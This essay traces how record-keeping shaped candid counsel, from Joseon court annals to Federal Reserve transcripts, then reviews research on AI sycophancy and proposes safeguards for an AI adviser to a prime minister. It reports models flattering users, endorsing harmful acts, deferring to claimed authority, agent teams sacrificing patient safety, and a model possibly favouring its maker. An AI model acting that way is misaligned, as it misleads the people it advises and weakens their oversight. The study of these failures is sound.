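In Joseon Korea, court historians attended the king's meetings and wrote down what he and his officials said. They also kept private drafts at home that included their opinions of the people involved. When the king died, a temporary office collected these drafts and compiled the annals of his reign. Clerks then washed the ink off the drafts. The new king was not supposed to read the drafts or the annals.

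Kings disliked this. When King Taejong fell off his horse while hunting in 1404, he told his attendants not to let the historian know. The annals record both the fall and the remark. In 1431 his son Sejong asked to see the annals of Taejong's reign. His ministers replied that later kings would follow his example and that historians would then be afraid to write the truth, so he gave way. Eight centuries earlier, Taizong of Tang had made the same request and prevailed over his historians' objections.

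An official whose criticism the king ignored had some compensation, because later generations would know from the annals that he had been right. The annals also gave a king who cared about his reputation a reason to behave well while the historian was watching.

The drafts were less well protected from powerful officials, who ran the compiling office and were often still alive when it opened them. In 1469 the government ordered historians to put their names on their drafts for the previous reign. One of them, Min Su, had written unflattering things about senior ministers. He secretly got his draft back and toned it down. When the government found out, it made him a slave and executed two colleagues, one who had helped him and one who had altered his own draft.

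In 1498 officials were compiling the annals of King Seongjong, the father of the reigning king, Yeonsangun. The historian Kim Il-son had included in his draft an essay by his late teacher, Kim Jong-jik, that lamented an ancient Chinese emperor murdered by a subject. Readers could take it as an attack on Yeonsangun's great-grandfather Sejo, who had seized the throne from his young nephew in 1455 and later had him killed. According to the usual account, a senior compiler, Yi Geuk-don, had also found embarrassing stories about himself in the draft. He told a political ally, who told the king.

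Yeonsangun demanded the relevant passages, and officials copied them out for him. He had Kim Il-son and several others executed, had the dead teacher's body dug up and beheaded, and banished many more. This was the first of his two purges, and many of the victims had served in the Three Offices. Yi lost his post for not reporting the matter sooner.

Kim had written about a king who had been dead for thirty years, but Yeonsangun owed his throne to that king's crime. The rule that kept the drafts from the king depended on everyone who handled them wanting to follow it. It failed once an official mentioned in the drafts had a reason to break it and the king was willing to kill people for what they had written.

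### The signature clause of 1701

In England, Parliament tried to use records against the opposite fault, advisers who went along with the king too easily. Between 1698 and 1700 William III negotiated treaties with France to divide the Spanish empire, and told few of his English ministers. When the details came out, the House of Commons wanted to punish somebody. By convention the king could do no wrong, so the blame had to fall on his advisers. But the real discussions had taken place in small private meetings, so it was hard to prove who had advised what.

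The Act of Settlement of 1701 chose the Hanoverian family to succeed to the throne. Once the new family came to power, the Act required the government to conduct business that belonged to the Privy Council, the king's formal body of advisers, in the council itself. Every councillor who advised and consented to a decision would have to sign it. Under another clause, a royal pardon could not stop an impeachment, in which the Commons prosecuted a minister before the House of Lords. A councillor's signature would therefore be evidence against him, and the king could not save him from the trial.

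The clause made it risky to agree with the king. A councillor who thought a treaty was foolish now had a reason not to sign it, because the missing signature would protect him if Parliament investigated. But the king would see that it was missing before Parliament did. The clause also put honest supporters of a risky policy in the same danger as flatterers, since both would have signed.

Bacon had advised kings to present decisions as their own, which made it harder to blame a counsellor. The clause made it easier, and politicians soon decided it was unworkable. Critics said that nobody would give advice if he had to sign it and might face impeachment years later. The Privy Council was also too large to keep a secret, and ministers were already doing the real work in a smaller cabinet. Some of the leading Whigs had faced impeachment over the treaties in 1701. Parliament repealed the clause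 in 1706, eight years before the first Hanoverian king arrived.

Since the clause never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have made councillors more honest. They might have refused to sign anything risky, or made their decisions over dinner and gone to the council only to sign.

### Who reads the record, and when

A record protects a candid adviser when its readers can punish flattery and the patron cannot easily use it against him, but it discourages him from speaking when it gives the patron or a rival better evidence of what he said. In the invented figures used earlier, speaking was worth −3 to an adviser and silence 0. Suppose Parliament will later read the minutes, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it imposes a penalty of 10 on everyone who let a bad plan pass. Silence is now worth −4, so he speaks. But if the king's favourite can also read the minutes the next morning,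 and this doubles the chance of reprisal to 20 per cent, speaking is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so he keeps quiet.

Florentine notaries recorded who advised what, which was less dangerous than it would have been at a royal court because the priors who heard the advice left office within two months. The Korean system also relied on delay, but only until the king died, when the ministers and historians were still alive.

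President Kennedy's tapes are good evidence because advisers cannot adjust what they say to suit a record they don't know about. History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, also by Stern, compares the tapes with Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*. Robert Kennedy wrote that he had supported a blockade instead of an attack, but the tapes show him pressing for an invasion from the first day. He also wrote that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, often could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. Without the tapes, an adviser who had called for restraint at the time would have had little evidence to dispute a colleague's later claim to have done the same.

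A patron can rely on this kind of secrecy only until somebody finds out. Staff at the US Federal Reserve taped its interest-rate committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not know that transcripts survived. The members found out in 1993, and the Federal Reserve began publishing each transcript five years after the meeting. The chairman and most of the members stayed the same, so researchers could compare the discussions before and after the change.

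Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that after the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its rate-setting meetings, members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat reported in 2018 that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared and brought more data, and judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. That may not hold for advisers in greater danger, such as Kim Il-son's colleagues, who risked execution for what they wrote, whereas a central banker risks embarrassment when the transcript appears five years later.

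## How AI advisers come to flatter, and what it does to the people they advise

People who spoke at royal councils and central bank meetings could lose their careers, and some could lose their lives. An AI model that advises a minister can lose neither, yet it still tends to agree with him, mainly because of how companies train these systems. Philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs to hold back, as a human flatterer does, but *sycophancy* requires only more agreement than the facts support. Researchers can test for it by changing a user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes too.

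### How ratings reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developer then shows people pairs of its answers and asks which is better. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

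Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser about his plan to close three of his five regional offices by June, which he thinks will save £4 million. In one answer, the adviser calls the plan decisive and sets out a timetable. In another, it asks whether the leases can end in June and warns that redundancy pay could wipe out the first year's savings. The second answer is more useful, but a rater with only a few minutes knows nothing about the leases, and the first answer is pleasant and gives the minister what he seems to want. Say 60 raters in 100 choose the first answer.

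Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. A standard version of the method multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) raised to some power, which is higher when the designers let the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, a power of 5 makes it give the flattering one 88 per cent of the time, and a power of 10 raises that to 98 per cent.

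Those figures assume that training runs its full course and that nothing else affects the result. Companies also reward accuracy, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But nobody can check the advice about closing the offices until the minister has closed them.

This process can produce a flatterer even if nobody wants one, just as the boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men need not want one. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* adds that sycophancy can be helpfulness taken too far, because a model that assumes the user is right appears more helpful. It cites a test in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

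### From the 2023 assistants to the GPT-4o update

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported sycophancy in five leading assistants. The assistants praised writing more when the user said he liked it, and often abandoned a correct answer when asked if they were sure. The researchers also studied which answers people preferred, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of their choice.

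On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the new version had tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company thought that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

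The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the users who tried it first. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". It also repeats a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained a model to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities, much like the assessment Cambyses had asked Prexaspes for.

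### Newer models

Recent models still defer to users, but some do it much more than others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave factual questions to two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and added a sentence in which the user favoured a different answer from the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's answer 78 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 21 per cent. (On half the questions the user was right, so some of the switches were improvements.)

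Opus 5 therefore looks like the better adviser, but it was also less likely to accept better evidence. When the same suggestion came from a source such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98 per cent of the time and Opus 5 only 27 per cent. Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to learn from reliable sources.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent examiner would. The user's mistaken opinion had about the same effect in both cases. Shapira and colleagues conclude that much of this sycophancy occurs because the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. Training could still be a cause, though, because a habit created by people's ratings could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

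### Advice about quarrels

Researchers can test agreement about facts fairly easily because there is a right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people ask AI about their own behaviour. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* the following March.

They gave 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Two thousand of the queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all these users, but on average the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. In another set of queries, users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the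 models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

The published summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but that figure comes from gaps in percentage points, not a ratio. For general requests for advice, the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people endorsed the user in 39 per cent of replies that clearly took a side, and the models in between 77 and 94 per cent. The models averaged about 87 per cent, 48 points higher than people and more than twice their rate. A rate 49 per cent higher than people's would have been only 58 per cent.

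The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (The preprint had 1,604, because it did not include the second experiment.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had ruled against the user, and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed one of their own real quarrels with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable.

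| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Participant's own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones.

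Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13 per cent more willing to consult it again. Those who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

Stanford University (2026) reports that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable, partly because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. For two years, one user had deceived a girlfriend by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied in academic language about a genuine desire to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". Erasmus thought the deadliest flatterers were those who seemed candid, and a neutral tone may disguise flattery in the same way.

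### Advice about money and other choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a sycophantic AI can still improve people's decisions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

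The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it made choices less polarised. Without it, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and talking to it closed about a fifth of that gap. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot also slightly reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer.

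One participant was inclined to sign up for many dull counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this would bring in more money, then warned against taking on too many. People who lean towards one choice have often overlooked the reasons against it, so hearing even a few can tell them something new.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to help users feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. The share of considerations supporting that choice rose to 77 per cent, and the chatbot no longer brought people's choices measurably closer together. It seems to have reduced errors by less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making people more certain of their choices.

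### How both results can hold

The two studies made different comparisons, so they could both be correct. Cheng and colleagues compared a flatterer with a critic, and none of their participants decided without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant. To take invented numbers, suppose people in a quarrel would rate how right they were at 5 out of 7 if they consulted nobody, 4.7 after talking to an ordinary assistant, 5.2 after a determined flatterer and 4 after a critic. Their ratings would be 30 per cent higher after the flatterer than after the critic, but slightly lower after the ordinary assistant than if they had consulted nobody.

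The topics were different too. Telling someone to apologise to his sister might threaten his opinion of himself in a way that correcting his tax estimate does not. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where identity or ego is involved. A minister who asks for a revenue forecast is in a similar position to their participants, while one who asks whether he was right to sack his deputy is closer to the people in the quarrels. A ruler deciding whether to continue a war he started is probably in both positions.

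The findings on what users want also seem to conflict. People preferred the flatterer to the critic, but found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. They may like some flattery without wanting ever more of it. If so, companies may already be supplying about the amount that sells. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024.

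### Disputes over measurement

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring it, including describing the user to the model, asking "Are you sure?" and having a second model judge the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the answers flattering. Some tests also cannot distinguish sycophancy from ordinary unreliability, since a model that changes its answer when challenged may just have been uncertain. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have asked people how it comes across.

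The choice of test can reverse a model's ranking. According to The Decoder, the Qwen model in the *Science* study sided with 79 per cent of the Reddit users the forum had judged in the wrong, more than any other model. But in the preprint it endorsed 22 per cent of the harmful acts, fewer than any other model.

The size of the gap also depends on how replies are counted. Most replies to the general requests for advice did not clearly take a side, and Cheng and colleagues left these out of their main figures. If we include them, people explicitly endorsed the user in about 12 per cent of replies, GPT-5 in 39 per cent and one small model from the French company Mistral in 11 per cent. Most of the models still endorse users more than people do, but the gap is much smaller than 48 points.

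Critics can also question the comparison with people. The researchers compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel. In a July 2026 letter to *Science* about the study, quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

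A ruler would learn more from comparing models with human advisers who depend on him, because strangers on Reddit need nothing from the person they are judging. A model could agree with its user far more than those strangers do and still be franker than most kings' ministers, but none of these studies tested that.

### Do models defer more to important people?

The evidence is thin on whether AI models defer more to users who claim authority. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models reacted when a user disputed their answers to economics questions neutrally, assertively or as an expert in the field. The models generally gave way more as the user's authority rose, though the pattern varied between models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that most of the eight models they tested were swayed less by a user who claimed to be an expert than by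 a note citing a "verified source". They also cite earlier research in which a user's stated expertise made little difference by itself.

Other experiments varied the rank of someone other than the user. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that a person of a stated rank favoured a wrong answer. The models had answered all of the questions correctly without a hint. Attributing the wrong answer to a first-year student had almost no effect, but attributing it to a board-certified physician cut their accuracy to between 15 and 34 per cent. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) had two copies of the same model work together and found that the copy labelled a junior trainee deferred more than the copy labelled a senior expert.

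None of these experiments described the user as a president or chief executive, and they mostly varied the user's expertise rather than power. A model may be right to give a physician's opinion on a medical question some extra weight, because that opinion is evidence. But being president does not make someone's guess at the number of enemy warships better evidence. To test deference to power, researchers would need to change only the user's rank and keep his knowledge the same.

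The South Korean games company Krafton had bought the developer Unknown Worlds and faced a further payment of up to $250 million. *AI Sycophancy* (Li, 2026) recounts that Krafton's chief executive bypassed the company's lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying without breaking the law. As he kept asking, ChatGPT gradually endorsed his reasoning and helped plan the removal of the developer's founders. In March 2026 a Delaware court found that Krafton had made up its reasons for the dismissals afterwards, and ordered it to reinstate the developer's chief executive. The case is not evidence that rank made a difference, because a persistent clerk might have got the same help from ChatGPT.

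### The AI and the courtier

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with human flatterers. A courtier flatters deliberately, to gain something, and may steer the conversation towards something he can praise. An AI usually flatters only after the user has expressed a view or a feeling. A courtier also often flatters in front of other people, who may mock him or tell the king he is wrong. Conversations with an AI are usually private, so nobody else is there to object.

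Training can lead an AI to flatter people even though it has no career to protect. A courtier learns what to say by seeing what happened to the last man who spoke up, and training adjusts a model according to which answers people liked. The company that makes the model also depends on users coming back for its revenue. People noticed when a king dismissed a frank minister, but a user who tires of a frank model can switch to a competitor's in a minute without explaining himself to anyone. The company then loses a customer and may train the next version to be more agreeable.

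A king's anger could silence a whole court, but one user's displeasure normally has little effect on a model that millions of people use. A president who uses an ordinary commercial model may therefore get roughly the same flattery as everyone else. A company that built a model for one government and depended on that contract would be much more like a courtier.

A courtier who praises a bad plan may admit what he thinks of it if the king can convince him that it is safe. The experiment with the independent examiner suggests that a promise of secrecy would not work on a model. But those models had answered the same questions correctly when the prompt included nobody's opinion, so a patron may get a better answer by asking before he gives his own. Bacon's advice to hide one's inclination should be easier to follow with an AI than with old counsellors, because a model that keeps no record of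 earlier conversations has no information about the user beyond what he has typed.

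## Designing an AI adviser for a powerful user

Suppose a country has threatened to fire on merchant ships that use a disputed strait. The prime minister of a neighbouring country wants her navy to escort the ships, and has said so in a speech. The escorts might make the other side back down, or they might start a war. She asks an AI model to explain why escorting the ships is the right response.

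She will probably get a good explanation, because that is what she asked for. Her office could use most of the old safeguards to get her better advice, none of which requires a new kind of AI. Researchers have tested only some of them on AI, and hardly ever with a user whom other people fear.

### Asking before she gives her view

Bacon told kings to keep their inclination to themselves while they took advice. For the prime minister, an official could write the opening question before she joins the conversation. He might ask what would probably happen over the next three months with and without escorts, and how likely the other country is to fire. The office would save the AI's answer, say a 30 per cent chance that the country fires, before she starts arguing.

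The saved answer is useful because models can later change their answers to agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues sometimes waited until a model had answered correctly before telling it that the user favoured a wrong answer, and models still switched. If the estimate falls from 30 to 10 per cent after the prime minister says the other side is bluffing, the official can look for new evidence that justifies the change. If he finds none, the prime minister should go back to 30 per cent.

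She should also be careful when quoting other people, because models are swayed more easily by a source that seems reliable than by the user. In the same experiments, a user who merely attributed a wrong answer to a lookup tool swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. So if she types "intelligence thinks they're bluffing", she may sway the model more than by giving her own opinion, even if the intelligence chief said only that a bluff was possible. The office should attach his report instead of letting her summarise it. This is especially useful if the report contradicts her, because when the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often adopted the source's.

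A user's question can reveal her view even if she never states it. "How should we announce the escorts?" implies that the decision has already been made. The first reply to such a question may matter a good deal. Conlon and Schwardmann found that on tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive, talking to it did less to narrow the gap between people with opposite leanings.

### Hiding who she is and what she wants

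The Han governor Zhao Guanghan cut his informants' names off their letters to protect them. The prime minister's office would instead remove the patron's name, so that the adviser does not know whom it might please. An official could use an account with no record of her earlier conversations and present the escorts as one of three options in a staff paper.

Hiding a powerful user's opinion probably matters more than hiding her name, since models followed a user's opinion about as much when the user would never see the answer as when she would. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than from the user. Attributing a plan to somebody else may therefore help even if the model can tell that the user likes it.

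But the model may still guess who is asking, because few people need advice on where to send a navy. If it can search the web, it may also find her speech. Hiding her position can also remove facts the adviser needs, such as a promise she has made to an ally, which limits her options but also hints at the one she prefers. The office could ask the question once with the promise and once without it, then check whether the promise justifies any difference between the answers.

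### Measuring whether rank changes the answer

Her office can test whether the model defers to her because of her position. It collects 200 yes-or-no questions and puts each to the model twice. In one version the user believes the answer is yes, and in the other she believes it is no. If the model agrees with the user both times, it has reversed its answer, and one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody in the office knows which.

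Suppose the model reverses 30 of 200 answers (15 per cent) for an ordinary user and 50 of 200 (25 per cent) for a head of government. The 10-point gap might be due to chance. If the office had used a different set of 200 questions for each user, a standard calculation would put the real gap between about 2 and 18 points.

Using the same questions for both users gives a clearer result. Suppose the model reversed 22 answers for both users, 8 for only the ordinary user and 28 for only the head of government. If rank made no difference, the 36 answers reversed for only one user should divide fairly evenly between the two. A split as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen by chance less than once in 800 tests.

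Models also vary in how they answer the same question, so some reversals are accidental. The office can estimate how many by counting the pairs in which the model disagreed with the user both times, which flattery cannot explain. If it finds 5 such pairs for each user, then about 5 of each user's reversals are probably accidental too. That leaves roughly 25 reversals for one user and 45 for the other, so the difference between them remains.

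A head of government also reads secret reports, so the model might have a good reason to give her opinion more weight. The office should therefore add an official who reads the same reports but has no power over anyone.

| User described to the model (invented figures) | Reversed answers out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 30 | 15% |
| Official who reads the same secret reports | 44 | 22% |
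| Head of government | 50 | 25% |

On these figures, most of the gap comes from what the prime minister is presumed to know. Her power accounts for at most 6 of the 20 extra reversals, which is few enough to be due to chance. On questions where secret reports don't help, such as arithmetic, the official's figure should drop to about 15 per cent. If the prime minister's figure stays at 25 per cent, the model is deferring to her rank.

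Even if her power caused the whole gap, hiding her rank would prevent only 20 reversals, while hiding her opinion could prevent nearly all 50.

A model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score on this test and be a terrible adviser. The office also needs questions in which the user offers good evidence and the model should change its answer. Some questions should resemble the ones she actually asks, since a model that resists pressure on chemistry may still yield to it on the strait.

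### A second model that objects, and a person who has to reply

The promoter of the faith saw the whole file on a candidate for sainthood, and the candidate's advocate had to answer his objections. For the escorts, the office could give a second model the same reports as the first and tell it to find the most serious objections to the plan. The defence minister would answer each objection in writing, and the cabinet would read the objections and answers together. A model could draft the answers, but the minister should sign them because he, unlike a model, can lose his reputation over a bad answer.

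Experiments with AI devil's advocates have had mixed results. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups were given predictions from a program that the researchers had deliberately made flawed by leaving Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of its training data. The program was right 66 per cent of the time overall but only 48 per cent for those defendants.

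An AI based on GPT-3.5 then joined some of the discussions as devil's advocate. When it challenged the program's prediction and kept responding to what people said, groups became better at judging when to rely on the program, though mainly in ordinary cases and not in those the program handled worst. When it challenged the group's majority instead, it made no significant difference to that judgment. People who had argued with the more successful version made the best decisions but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their group's teamwork. A prime minister who judged her advisers by how meetings felt might well dismiss a useful one.

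The largest improvement came in a study of hiring decisions, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). Members of groups of three strangers each received different facts about three candidates for a university job, and no member could identify the best candidate alone. Without help, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right one. Other groups had an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too easily. When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, and the same number did when it wrote to each member privately.

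The AI had no information about the candidates beyond what people typed, so it improved the decision without knowing the answer. But the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate and how much from the summaries and prompts. The groups also had no boss, and their members began with different favourites, whereas cabinet members may all start out leaning towards the prime minister's plan. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) studied 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

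One experiment did include differences in rank. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put three "seniors" and one "junior" in each of 24 groups and guided the junior towards a bolder option than the seniors preferred. The seniors got their way about 80 per cent of the time. When an AI raised objections of its own, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, but the decisions changed little.

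In another version of the experiment, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The AI also kept posting its own objections, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. This hid the junior almost completely, yet juniors' ratings of how safe they felt speaking up fell by about a quarter, from 4.25 to 3.17. Several juniors said the group had ignored their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior official who is worried about the escorts may do better to find a minister willing to raise the matter.

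These people were playing roles for an afternoon, and real juniors whose careers were at risk might value the protection more. Still, the seniors' reaction fits Nemeth's finding that listeners discount an objector who is only playing a part. None of the four experiments required anyone to answer the AI. The evidence for a duty to reply comes from human cases, such as the business-school groups whose critics had to accept a plan before it could go forward.

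### Putting one model in charge of the whole question

The prime minister's office might divide the work among several models. One analyzes the law of the sea, another the rival navy, and a third insurance costs, while a fourth combines their reports. Each could do its part well but leave it to someone else to warn that the plan may start a war.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents, models that can carry out tasks such as writing and running programs. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

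Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight other agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The prime minister's office would therefore learn little about how a team of a model's copies will behave by testing the model by itself, or on a single task.

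Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it, worked better, though how well it worked varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

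Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that a danger is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole sepsis program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix it. Accounting for these three differences shrank the gap between teams and single agents by 84 per cent. In the news task, the same behaviour explained less of the gap.

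For the escorts, the office could make one model responsible for judging whether to send the ships at all. It would see every file and could send any part of the plan back for more work. Before anyone started, an official would write down what the plan must not risk, such as an exchange of fire with no way to stop it. Like a safety lead, Israel's contrary-case unit had a clear job, but it could not change the assessments it criticised.

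The study used only Anthropic's models, and it measured how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they told a patron unwelcome things. The closest test was a set of tasks in which agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to do things like evade sanctions. The researchers ran these tasks with neutral instructions and with instructions that put business first. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

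### Fresh sessions and different models

A Venetian councillor served for a year and then had to leave, so the doge had little time to win him over. A prime minister's office can replace an AI adviser in seconds by starting a new conversation. After an hour of argument, the old conversation is full of the prime minister's opinions, but a new one contains only what her office puts into it.

The new session also lacks all the useful information in the old one, so the office needs a file of facts to give to each new session. Someone has to keep the prime minister's preferences out of this file, because an official who wants to please her could easily write one that makes the escorts look sensible. A colleague who opposes the escorts should check it.

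Asking a fresh copy of the same model will not remove a mistake the model learned in training, and asking another company's model may not either. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested came from eight companies and were, on average, about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment. If three models from three companies support the escorts, the prime minister has better evidence than if one does, but not three times as much.

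She could also keep asking models until one gives the answer she wants. Suppose each model independently has a 30 per cent chance of endorsing the escorts. If she asks five, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will endorse them, and she can take that answer to the cabinet. Emperor Ferdinand II did something similar when he consulted a group of theologians after his confessor objected to peace. To prevent this, the office should decide in advance how many models to ask and show the cabinet all the answers.

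### Logs that someone else can read

A log of the prime minister's conversations with AI models would show whether she asked five models and reported only one answer. It should include her questions, the answers, the version of each model and any standing instructions from her office. Someone she can't dismiss, such as a national auditor, should keep it.

The Korean annals and the Federal Reserve's transcripts could make human advisers cautious. A log is unlikely to make a model much more or less candid, since its answers seem to depend little on who will read them. The log would mostly affect the prime minister, who might stop asking questions that make her look ignorant or frightened, even though she needs to ask them, especially before a possible war.

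The auditor could leave the conversations sealed for some years unless the government had used force or a court ordered their release. In the meantime, he could run the reversal test on her real questions without publishing them, by taking a question from the log, switching the opinion she had expressed and checking whether the advice changed too. Over a year, he might learn that the model's advice on budgets stays the same but its advice on foreign policy changes to match her opinion.

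The prime minister could avoid the log by using an ordinary chatbot on her own phone. English politicians similarly worried that the signature clause of 1701 would push the real discussions elsewhere. Requiring important decisions to rest on logged advice would help a little, but she could still decide using the chatbot and then ask the official model for a justification.

### What she may switch off

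Jesuit generals could not abolish the office of admonitor, and no doge could dismiss councillors elected by the Great Council. An AI's user often has more power over their adviser, because one sentence is enough to tell the model to stop criticising. Whoever writes the standing instructions can also turn a model's mild flattery into determined flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann's second chatbot showed.

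A prime minister has good reasons to adjust her AI adviser. She may want short answers late at night, and minor matters such as seating plans don't need many objections. Her office could let her choose how the model criticises decisions, but prevent her from turning off its criticism for a short list of grave ones.

| What the prime minister wants | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Shorter or gentler answers | She can |
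| Harsher criticism | She can |
| No objections on routine business | She can, and the log records it |
| No objections on the use of force | The cabinet, but not while a decision is pending |
| Deleting part of the log | Nobody in her office |

The list has to be short, because readers soon learn to skip objections that appear on everything. It also needs an exception for emergencies. If the other country may fire tomorrow, she should be able to send the ships tonight and have the defence minister answer the objections within three days. That order works because ships can turn back, but the delay would have to come before a missile strike.

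These limits depend on the people who enforce them. Li Linfu silenced the Tang critics without abolishing any posts, by making them report to the chief ministers first. A prime minister could similarly suppress the model's objections by having a loyal aide soften them in a summary for the cabinet, so the cabinet should receive the model's own text.

### The maker as a second patron

The company that makes the model also controls the adviser, because it trains and updates the model and can withdraw it. The company's interests may differ from the prime minister's, particularly if she is considering a law on AI or if the company hopes to sell software to her navy. The adviser might then give her advice that favors the company, even if that advice flatters nobody in her government.

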